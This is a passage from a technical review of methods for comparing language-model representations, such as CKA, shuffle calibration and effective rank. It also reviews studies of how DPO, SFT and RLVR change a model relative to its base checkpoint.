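The usual remedy is a debiased estimator that leaves out the diagonal. Let $K^\circ$ and $L^\circ$ be the two models' tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, and let $k_i$ and $l_i$ be their row sums. Define

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}K^\circ_{ij}L^\circ_{ij}+\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\sum_i l_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right].$$

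Debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$, where $H$ is the unbiased estimator of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. The first term of $H$ measures how well the two models' similarities between different prompts agree. Its other two terms centre those similarities without bringing back the diagonal, which compares each prompt with itself. In Murphy and colleagues' data, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled recordings. For real recordings, it showed slight similarity with brain scans and none with magnetic recordings.

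Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles of the prompts, with a typical deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.007 for 200 prompts. Debiased CKA can be negative. It is −0.5 for models A and B in the four-prompt example, which share no axis, while ordinary CKA is 0.

They also give the exact average of ordinary CKA over shuffles:

$$\mathrm{floor}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

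PR is the participation ratio, and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. Like effective rank, the participation ratio counts the directions that carry variance, but it gives less weight to weak ones. Gaussian data with 200 prompts and 4,096 units have a participation ratio of about 190, which gives the floor of 0.95 again. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, and a participation ratio of 20 would lower the floor for 200 prompts to 0.10.

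*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models need hundreds at every depth. A single similarity floor therefore won't suit every model or layer.

Tuning does not change a model's width, so width alone cannot create an apparent effect of tuning. But tuning can change the participation ratio, which moves the floor. If the ratio falls from 40 to 20 in two models, the floor for 200 prompts drops from 0.20 to 0.10. That drop may lower ordinary CKA between the models even if their representations are as similar as before.

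Noise can hide similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong, irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can lower their CKA to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of signal directions. This could happen if each row is an average over a few sampled answers. Measuring too few units also lowers CKA. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compared two sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one animal, and ordinary CKA was far below the true value, which is 1 on average. Recording every unit avoids this problem in a language model.

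### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the prompts correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, recompute the score, and repeat at least 200 times.
3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$.
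4. Report $s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(0,\;(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)\right)$, for a score whose maximum is 1.

A calibrated score of 0 means the real pairing scored no higher than shuffled pairings typically do, and 1 still means perfect similarity. In the example above, the raw score was 0.965 and the threshold would be about 0.954, so the calibrated score is about 0.24, close to the true 0.25. The shuffles also yield a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores that are at least $s$, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.

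Gröger and colleagues tested the calibration method on unrelated random data with 128 to 4,096 samples and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Raw CKA and Procrustes similarity rose with width, while neighbour overlap and RSA stayed near their chance levels of $k/(n-1)$ and zero. Calibration brought all four measures to zero, and calibrated CKA agreed closely with the debiased estimator. On pairs of real image networks given the same 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the networks' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

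### Searching for the best-matching layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs, so this method makes them look more similar.

Taking the maximum similarity over many layer pairs inflates the score, and calibrating each pair first does not fix this, as Gröger and colleagues showed in simulations with up to 128 layers per model. The null distribution of the maximum has to come from the same search, which means applying the same shuffle to every layer, taking the maximum over all pairs, and repeating this with new shuffles.

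They then applied the method to Huh and colleagues' evidence for convergence. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images and captions, using the highest-scoring pair of layers for each. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
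| Procrustes similarity (fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

After calibration, the trend in the global scores largely disappeared, but the trend in the neighbour scores remained. All 204 pairs still showed similarity significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

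Two later papers dispute parts of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* compared models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and found that this more global agreement also grew with capability after calibration. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap.

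A more serious objection concerns how the maximum is calibrated. The highest score and the highest floor may come from different pairs of layers, and the highest floor sets the threshold. Suppose two small models have a best score of 0.30 and a highest floor of 0.10, while two large ones have 0.35 and 0.20. Calibration gives 0.22 for the small models and 0.19 for the large ones, which reverses their order. In the LLaMA-1 family, this kind of calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The correlation also disappeared in BLOOMZ and shrank to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but it stayed at 0.89 in Pythia.

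When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. The evidence is thin for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, which had only three sizes each. Shi and colleagues also disagree with Gröger and colleagues about debiased CKA, finding that calibration barely changed its trend. However, Shi and colleagues measured trends with size within each family, while Gröger and colleagues pooled families and ranked them by capability. It is still unclear whether global structure converges as models improve.

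A study of tuning has a further reason to fix the layers in advance. Tuning doesn't change a model's number of layers, so the search is equally large before and after. But the search may select layer 12 before tuning and layer 30 after it, and part of the change in score would then come from the difference between those layers.

### A few strong directions

CKA weights directions by their variance, so a single strong direction can decide the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the points in a representation move away together. Centre the data, let a share $\rho$ of the points stay where they are, and move the rest ever further in one direction. The CKA between the original and the altered data approaches

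$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the points that stayed and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of all points. A single outlier is enough. If one prompt in 1,000 moves far from the rest, and it had an average length and the data a participation ratio of 25, the limit is 0.005.

Teaching a model to refuse some requests could have this effect on a whole group of prompts. In the eight-prompt example, the shared refusal axis raised the CKA between models A and B from 0 to 0.99, which looks like convergence. But the CKA between A before and after the change is only 0.11, which looks like a major reorganization, even though the arrangement of prompts within each group is exactly the same as before.

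Davari and colleagues also showed that a CKA score may have little to do with a network's behaviour. They retrained an image classifier to produce whatever CKA scores they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point from 85.9%. They note that such extreme cases may never arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance.

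Some units in language models have much larger activations than the rest. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of training one model on another's internal states, found that the largest average absolute activation of any unit was 32 to 83 times the median across five models. Two models of the same lineage shared 93% of their top 1% of units. Centring doesn't remove variation in these units across prompts, and any such variation could keep CKA between a tuned model and its base near 1 however much the other units changed.

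One remedy is to repeat the calculation without the strongest directions. *LastOPD* removed the top 1% of units from each model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared a model's activations on clean and altered text, found the five units that varied most on the clean text, and dropped them from both sets. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removed the leading principal components before RSA. When comparing a tuned model with its base, it makes sense to choose the units from the base model and remove the same ones from both, because choosing separately for each model would change which units the score covers.

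A comparison that removes strong directions will miss the effect of tuning if tuning acts mainly on one of them. Preprocessing can even reverse a conclusion. When Shi and colleagues clipped the BLOOMZ models' activations and scaled each vector to length 1, CKA and neighbour overlap with vision models rose with model size, with trends of 0.70 and 0.84. When they only scaled the vectors, both measures fell with size, with trends of −1.00 and −0.92. Studies should therefore report results with and without the strong directions side by side.

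### What the prompts have in common

A strong direction can also come from the prompts, as in the earlier example of a set that is half code and half conversation. Suppose this split carries 20% of the variance in each of two models. Let the other 80% lie evenly along 50 directions that the models do not share at all. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.8^2/50}=0.76.$$

The models agree on only one distinction out of 51 but still score 0.76. Debiasing or adding more prompts would not correct this, because it is not a sampling error.

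*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) found this problem in image models. When the images covered many categories, the lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA, probably because they could learn little beyond the categories. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the broad categories and revealed differences between the architectures' representations. This restriction is similar to Kriegeskorte and colleagues' check within categories.

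An ordinary shuffle cannot show whether similarity between models extends beyond broad categories of prompts, because it destroys the categories along with everything else. *Skin-Deep* (2026), for example, found that CKA between instruction-tuned models from different families exceeded every shuffled score. The representations are therefore related, but the similarity may come only from broad categories. Shuffling code prompts only with other code prompts, and conversations only with other conversations, keeps the categories in the null distribution, so only finer similarity can exceed it.

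Shuffling must also account for dependence between rows, because Gröger and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the rows are interchangeable. If 1,000 rows consist of 50 paraphrases each of 20 questions, they are not independent, and neither are many tokens from one text. The shuffle should move such rows together as a block. For other shared properties, such as length, Gröger and colleagues point to earlier work that uses regression to remove the effect of input similarity from the scores.

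Even a well-balanced set of inputs gives only one estimate of similarity, and that estimate can be unstable if the set is too small. In their comparison across datasets, Ciernik and colleagues found that most versions of CKA gave stable estimates with 10,000 images, but the version most sensitive to short distances needed 30,000. Those numbers may not apply to text, but studies that use a few hundred prompts should at least resample the prompts and report how much the score varies.

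Neighbour overlap can fall sharply as the set of inputs grows. With $k=10$, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. If the number of prompts changes, $k$ should change in proportion.

High similarity doesn't show that two models have learned the same solution, or any solution. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* trained small networks of three designs on five artificial tasks, such as modular arithmetic. CKA between designs stayed moderate even when all of them performed near chance, perhaps because they shared the structure of the data or simple shortcuts. The paper recommends reading CKA together with task performance, probes, and the similarity between copies of one design trained from different random seeds. For preference tuning, the equivalent of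 the last check is to tune the same base model several times with different seeds. If a change in similarity is no larger than the variation between those runs, it is weak evidence of an effect.

### Reading the base and tuned models in the same way

A tuned model normally receives a prompt inside a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, while a base model normally receives plain text. Fortier and colleagues' prompting experiments suggest that this difference in format can be mistaken for an effect of training.

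The mismatch in prompt format is worst at the last token. Plain-text prompts may end with a question mark, a full stop or a word, and their representations may group by ending. A chat template ends every prompt with the same marker. If only the tuned model uses the template, this grouping disappears after tuning, and the representations seem to have narrowed. Two tuned models can also seem to have converged, because neither has the grouping any longer.

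Running the base and tuned models with both plain text and the chat template helps show whether the format caused a difference between them. If the difference appears in both formats, the format did not cause it. If it appears only with the template, the cause is harder to identify, because the base model may have seen few or no examples of the template's markers in training.

The choice between the last token and an average over tokens matters because similarity can depend on the position in the text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.875 between models before they reach a decision and only 0.274 after it. Two studies of the same models could therefore report very different levels of similarity. Studies that compare models before and after preference tuning need to make the same choice both times, and they should state when a result holds for only one of the two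 options.

Averaging the token representations in a text lets the text's length affect measured similarity. If tokens vary independently around the text's mean, the variance of an average over $T$ tokens is proportional to $1/T$, so going from 50 tokens to 200 reduces that part of the variance to a quarter. Real tokens in a text are not independent, so the true reduction will be smaller. Still, if tuning makes answers longer, their averages will tend to lie closer together even if the model represents each token as before. *How Perturbations Propagate* removed differences in length by discarding texts shorter than 128 tokens and cutting the rest to 128, but this also leaves out short answers, which may differ in kind from longer ones.

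Models from different families divide text into tokens differently, so token 128 of the same text may fall in different sentences, and *Skin-Deep* warns that tokenization can affect CKA. Comparing representations at the end of the same sentence is better than comparing them at the same token count. Tokenization is less of a problem within one family, because a model and its tuned version usually share a tokenizer.

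The last choice is who writes the text. Giving both models the same fixed text keeps differences between their answers out of the comparison, but the result may depend on whose text it is, since an answer that is typical of the tuned model may be unusual for the base. *LastOPD* used text from its training rollouts and had every model read the same tokens at the same positions, which keeps the rows comparable. For tuning, a crossed design goes a step further:

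| | Answers written by the base model | Answers written by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model reads | 1 | 2 |
| Tuned model reads | 3 | 4 |

Only the weights change between cells 1 and 3 or between cells 2 and 4, while only the text changes between cells 1 and 2 or between cells 3 and 4. If each model reads its own answers, the comparison is between cells 1 and 4, where both change, so the more repetitive text alone could account for any increase in similarity.

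## How far tuning moves a model from its base

A model and its earlier checkpoint have the same tokenizer and width, and their units correspond, so comparing them avoids many of these problems. On ordinary text, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) hardly changes a model's representations, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's answers changes them a good deal. There is less evidence on preference tuning, and it is harder to interpret.

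### Verifiable rewards

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed three 8-billion-parameter models through mid-training and then RLVR. Mid-training used about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science. They gave each checkpoint the same inputs, 200 each from Wikipedia, general web pages and the GSM8K maths problems. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each input, then compared checkpoints layer by layer using linear CKA. The table gives the lowest scores they report.

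| Model | Base vs mid-trained | Mid-trained vs RLVR: Wikipedia | Mid-trained vs RLVR: web pages | Mid-trained vs RLVR: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 (maths, final layer) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.71 (web pages, layer 29) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 (maths, layer 48) | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |

The effect of mid-training depended on the model and the text. Granite's final layer, for instance, scored 0.63 on maths problems but about 0.89 on the other two kinds of text. RLVR left the geometry almost unchanged in every case. Mid-training also changed the weights, relative to their size, 580 times as much as RLVR did in Granite and 370 times as much in Nemotron-H.

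A model's abilities can change a lot even when CKA stays near 1. During RLVR, the LLaMA model's share of correct solutions on competition problems that were not in the training data rose from 43% to 65%, and Nemotron-H's rose from 62% to 83%.

It is also compatible with a loss of directions. Suppose one direction carries half of the variance and 100 others carry 0.5% each. If training deletes 14 of the weak directions, 7% of the variance disappears, but the CKA between the two checkpoints is still

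$$\sqrt{1-\frac{14\times 0.005^2}{0.5^2+100\times 0.005^2}}=0.9993,$$

which equals the lowest RLVR score in the table. The numbers are invented, but a few directions do dominate the variance in many language models. The small sample of 200 inputs also biases every score upwards, though this affects the mid-training scores more than the RLVR scores.

These results don't apply to preference tuning, which also ranks acceptable answers against each other and so can train a model to stop giving some of them.

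### Whose answers the model learns from

Reinforcement learning may move a model so little because it trains on the model's own answers. *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with SFT at similar accuracy on a new task. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was already post-trained, so the comparison measures drift from a tuned model, not a base model. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. For the maths and science tasks, the SFT examples came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

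On Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. The measure is CKNNA, the neighbour-based variant of CKA (a figure caption calls it CKA), so the 0.94 is not comparable with the 0.999 in *PRISM*. The formula as printed also leaves out unshared neighbours, which could make the drift look smaller than it was.

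The paper's explanation starts from the case where an answer is either right or wrong. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $S$ the set of correct answers to a prompt. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log\pi_0(S).$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The closest such $q$ to the starting model is therefore $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$, which removes the wrong answers and scales up the probabilities of the right ones in proportion. If the starting model is right 60% of the time, this distribution has a divergence of $-\log 0.6=0.51$. SFT might instead teach the model one correct answer that it used to give 5% of the time. Always giving that answer has a divergence of $-\log 0.05=3.0$.

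*RL's Razor* proves that reinforcement learning converges to the solution closest to the base model under idealized conditions, which real networks do not fully satisfy. Its experiments on science questions separated the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of also learning from wrong ones. Only training on the model's own answers made a difference, and both methods that did so changed its output probabilities less than SFT did. SimPO, a preference-tuning loss similar to DPO but without a reference model, behaved like SFT when it trained on a fixed set of right and wrong answers from other models.

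The CKNNA comparison covers only reinforcement learning and SFT, and the SimPO result concerns output probabilities, so neither shows how far DPO moves a model's internal representations. DPO might move them about as far as SFT does, because it also usually trains on a fixed set of answers.

### DPO and the models it differs from

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measure this more directly in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, again an already tuned model, with six methods on the same collection of maths solutions by a larger model. DPO learned from pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, so it learned to prefer correctness rather than a style or taste. All the methods used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, here only in the attention layers.

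On 100 GSM8K prompts, the DPO model's CKA with each of two other models, one trained with DFT and one with offline GRPO, was about 0.93 in the early layers and about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onward. DFT is a variant of SFT that weights each token by the probability the model already gives it. Offline GRPO weights each solution by how its reward compares with those of other solutions to the same problem. In a second experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the late-layer CKA was about 0.62. By contrast, the CKA between models trained with SFT and a reward-weighted version of it was above 0.99 at every layer.

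The late-layer CKA that the paper describes DPO as collapsing measures the similarity between two tuned models, so its fall shows that the training methods diverge. It does not show that DPO compressed the representations, because each model may still spread the prompts over as many directions as the starting model did.

It also does not show that DPO is the method that moved the model. Nikolich and colleagues do not report either tuned model's CKA with the starting model, but the triangle inequality limits these scores, because it holds for the angles whose cosines are the CKA scores. The CKA of 0.45 between the two tuned models corresponds to an angle of 63°, so at least one of them must be 31.6° or more from the starting model, which means its CKA with the start is at most 0.85. If the DPO model stayed close to the start, with a CKA of 0.99, the other model's CKA with the start could be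 no higher than 0.57.

Accuracy suggests that the other methods moved further.

| Model | Correct answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.0% |
| DPO | 94.2% |
| Online GRPO (trains on the model's own answers) | 93.7% |
| SFT | 87.6% |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3% |

DPO's update to the weights was also about 13 times smaller than those of the other offline methods. Most likely, DPO left the model close to its starting point, while SFT and similar methods moved it towards the larger model's solutions and made it worse. This is an inference, because a small change in the weights can still change the activations a lot.

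Even if that result is right, the loss function may not explain it. DPO ran with a learning rate ten times lower than the other offline methods and used about 1,800 pairs, while they used 75,000 solutions. In a separate SFT test, raising the learning rate tenfold made the update about three times larger and also changed its direction. Nikolich and colleagues could not match the rates because DPO became unstable at higher ones. The learning rate may also help explain why DPO's result here differs from SimPO's in *RL's Razor*, where the rates were at least 20 times higher.

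The directions of the weight updates don't show how far tuning moves a model's representations from those of its base. DPO's update was nearly orthogonal to SFT's, with a cosine of about 0.06, but two SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had a cosine of 0.07 at DPO's learning rate. Averaging two such SFT updates barely changed the loss, so models can reach much the same solution through nearly orthogonal weight changes. Comparing activations with those of the starting model would be more informative and would require only one more set of CKA scores.

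### Tuning on rated answers

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* is closer to ordinary preference tuning because it trains on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers to general requests. It also starts from already tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

Linear probes at each layer compared the last-token representations of a preferred and a rejected answer. KTO, which uses separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs, made preferences easier to read from these representations, as did GRPO. SimPO changed little, while DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in the Llama and Qwen models.

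Although DPO's internal changes are harder to read, it slightly improved both models' average scores on a conversation benchmark, from 6.33 to 6.45 out of 10 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen. ORPO reduced the Llama model's score to 2.12. The internal changes in that model may therefore come from a failed training run, which would make them weak evidence of what ORPO does when it works.

A probe also measures something narrower than a similarity score does. Its accuracy can drop because one preference-related direction has weakened or rotated, and CKA could miss that change if the direction accounted for little of the variance. The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible, and neither shows how far DPO moves a model's representations as a whole.

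### What fixed text leaves out

The CKA and CKNNA comparisons above used text that none of the tuned models had written, so they can miss changes that appear only when a model is answering. For example, DPO might teach a model to choose a river as the image as soon as it starts a metaphor about time. The model doesn't make that choice when it reads a Wikipedia paragraph, so its activations on the paragraph could be identical before and after training. Even the maths prompts in *PRISM* have this limitation, because they end before the solution, where the trained behaviour occurs.

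G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found evidence of such a change in Llama-3.1-70B. They studied quantities such as how improbable the latest token was under the model's prediction, and how uncertain the model's prediction of the next token was. For each quantity, they grouped token positions by its value and averaged the activations within each group. These averages form a curve through activation space, from low values to high ones. They then compared the base model's curves with those of its instruction-tuned version. The table shows results for eight quantities at layer 21.

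| Comparison | Cosine between matching points | CKA between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Base and tuned models, both reading web pages | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven quantities, 0.07 for one | Low for one quantity (0.19) |
| Base model reading web pages, tuned model reading its own answers | −0.06 to −0.38 | At least 0.79 for six quantities, 0.16 and 0.23 for two |

The two models used broadly the same directions on the same web pages, but the tuned model used different directions on its own answers. Most of the curves still kept their shape, and CKA ignores rotation, so it mostly did not detect the change. The paper's main text gives a CKA of only 0.2 to 0.5 for the comparison on the tuned model's answers. The appendix gives higher figures, and the main text does not explain the difference.

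Even the higher CKA scores are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. Both curves run from low values to high ones by construction, and two straight lines of evenly spaced points have a CKA of 1 whatever their directions. A score of 0.79 may show little more than that the values are in order in both models, so it is not comparable with a CKA computed across a varied set of prompts.

The second comparison also changes the model, the text and the format at once. To isolate the effect of the text, G. and Lindsey kept the tuned model and the chat format fixed and replaced the model's answers in a conversation with those of a small Qwen model. The curves were nearly as far apart as before. The same weights therefore produce different internal directions depending on which model wrote the answers.

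This control does not show that tuning created the difference, because it does not include the base model reading the same two sets of answers. A comparison of the models' outputs did include the base model. The measure was entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. The tuned Llama model was much more confident when reading its own answers than when reading those of four other models. The base model showed almost no such difference on the same texts.

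A further experiment compared the training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The base model was no more confident on its own text than on other models' text. After SFT, the model was more confident on its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, this extra confidence also appeared in the user's turn and without any chat format, and RLVR increased it slightly. DPO evidently changes how a model processes its own text, which tests on Wikipedia paragraphs would not reveal. However, each checkpoint read its own answers, so both the text and the weights changed from stage to stage.

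Fixed prompts may still capture part of the effect if they are open-ended and in chat format. G. and Lindsey ran prompts such as "Think of a food" 50 times each on Llama and found that the tuned model settled on a single topic far more often than the base model. They suggest that the tuned model's activations for the prompt already encode the topic before the model writes anything.

To test this, the researchers had the tuned model answer an open prompt and then judge whether someone else had written the start of its answer. While it was judging, they replaced its stored activations for the open prompt with those for a prompt that named a specific topic, such as haggis. This could make the model wrongly report that someone else had written its answer, so it evidently checks its answer against the activations for the prompt. But because the replacement prompt named its topic, the test does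 not prove that an open prompt's activations already contain a choice of topic.

### Whether the changed layers matter

A layer can change a lot without affecting the behaviour of interest, which may depend on a small change elsewhere. One way to test which changes matter is activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text and measures how the output changes.

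Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model on 80 pairs of answers that people had compared. Patching the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16, most increased the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Patching early or late layers had little effect, and patching in random activations had almost none. The paper labels the tuned model as DPO in one figure but describes it as supervised fine-tuned in the text, so the experiment does not isolate preference tuning.

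The weak effect in the late layers is puzzling. If each patch replaced the model's whole state at every token, patching the last layer would almost reproduce the tuned model's output. A small effect there would then mean that the tuned model favours the preferred answers only slightly more than the base does, and the large effect from patching the middle layers would occur only in the hybrid of the two models. Patching in the opposite direction, from the base into the tuned model, also had little effect. The middle layers' activations may therefore be enough to shift the base model's preferences without being necessary for the tuned model's.

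Chaudhury also found that four components of the tuned activations at layer 9 reproduced nearly the whole effect. This suggests that the preference effect is simple. The tuned model's representations may still occupy as many directions overall as the base model's, since tuning can add a simple preference signal without removing anything else.

The amount of drift was a poor predictor of how much patching would help. In a regression across layers, the only useful predictor was the distance between the two models' activations at layer 8. Its coefficient was negative, with larger distances predicting smaller gains.

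Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) conducted a larger study of the mismatch between change and importance, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. This was supervised training on single tasks, so the results may not apply to preference tuning.

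They measured how much each layer's attention patterns and representations changed, and then estimated how much each connection inside the tuned model contributed to the task. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}\cdot\Delta a_v\right]\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, and $\Delta a_v$ is the change in the input to $v$ when $u$ receives a version of the prompt without the key information. The product approximates the loss in performance without a separate run for each connection. Actual patching confirmed that the connections with high scores mattered more than random ones.

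The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were generally not the layers that changed most. The representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, so a comparison of only the final layers could miss the layers that contain most of the important connections. But the scores show which components the tuned model relies on, and some of those may work exactly as they did before training. Finding out which changes matter requires patching between checkpoints, as Chaudhury did.

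Other results also suggest that drift is an unreliable proxy for behaviour. In a small image-classification experiment in *RL's Razor*, the change in activations explained 52–55% of the variation in how much a network forgot, while the divergence in its outputs explained 96%. G. and Lindsey could read the tuned Llama model's uncertainty from its activations, but pushing the activations along the curve for uncertainty hardly changed how uncertain its output was, whereas pushing them along the curve for surprise did change it.

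Tuned and base models also share some usable structure. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied function vectors, which summarize a task as a single vector. To build one, they gave a model instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", found the 20 attention heads that contributed most to correct answers, and summed those heads' average outputs. They then removed the instruction and added the vector to the model's activations a third of the way through the network. In the best models, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

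Vectors from tuned models also worked in three of the base models, bringing accuracy close to the tuned models' level. In the Llama-3.2 base models, they had little effect or a slightly negative one. The transfer involved no rotation or other alignment. Where it worked, the base model's later layers could already use the tuned model's vector, so tuning probably made instructions better at producing a state that the base model could already act on.

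Davidson and colleagues then repeated the procedure at each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Instruction vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, but barely changed during the final reinforcement learning stage. DPO therefore separately affected how the model represents instructions, at least for simple tasks such as naming capitals.

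## Whether tuning narrows the spread inside one model

The CKA between a tuned model and its base can be the same whether training removed a direction or added one, so detecting compression requires measuring each checkpoint's spread separately. In the main study to do this, the model's representations of different inputs came to occupy more directions during SFT and DPO, even though answers usually lose most of their variety in those stages.

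### Counting directions

Take the activation matrix $X$ for $n$ inputs and subtract each column's mean to get $\tilde X$. The covariance matrix is $\Sigma=\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X/n$, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal directions. Let $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ be each direction's share of the total. Effective rank and the participation ratio both turn these shares into a count:

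$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Here are two spectra with the same total variance, 20:

| Eigenvalues | Shares | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25 each | 4 | 4 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.37 |

For the second spectrum, the entropy is $0.85\times0.163+3\times0.05\times2.996=0.588$, and $e^{0.588}=1.80$. The squared shares add up to 0.73, and $1/0.73=1.37$.

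The two counts differ more when there are many weak directions. Suppose one direction has half the variance and 1,000 weak ones split the other half equally. The effective rank is 63 and the participation ratio is 4.0. If training removes 500 of the weak directions and their variance is spread equally over the other 500, the effective rank falls to 45 but the participation ratio is still 4.0.

Weak directions can strongly affect behaviour. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li and colleagues removed directions from the representations of OLMo-2-7B and tested it on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 97% to 16%, which is worse than guessing, when they kept only the ten strongest directions, but stayed at 97% when they removed the fifty strongest. This is a reason to prefer effective rank, though that measure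 also gives very weak directions little weight.

Li and colleagues also fitted a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, to measure how steeply the spectrum falls. A larger $\alpha$ means variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With 4,096 units, an exact power law gives an effective rank of about 430 for $\alpha=1$ and about 5 for $\alpha=2$. Unlike effective rank, $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the number of units, which helps in comparing models of different widths.

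All three measures describe the shape of the spectrum and ignore its size, so they can mislead in both directions:

- Suppose a model has four directions with a variance of 1 each, and tuning adds a fifth with a variance of 16. The effective rank falls from 4 to 2.2, although the model has lost nothing.
- If tuning instead shrinks the dominant direction in the second spectrum from 17 to 1, the effective rank rises from 1.8 to 4. The model has gained no directions, and its total variance has fallen by four fifths.

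Reporting the total variance and the largest eigenvalues alongside the rank makes these cases visible.

Small samples also lower the participation ratio. If 4,096 directions are equally strong, even 10,000 inputs give a ratio of only about 2,900, so checkpoints are comparable only when they are measured on the same number of inputs.

Some papers apply the same formula to weight updates instead of representations. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) tracked updates made with LoRA, which limited their rank to 64. In its main training run, the median effective rank fell from 43.6 to 41.5 and ended at 42.0. This measures how many directions the weight updates used, and the tuned model's representations could still occupy hundreds or thousands of directions, most of them inherited from the base model.

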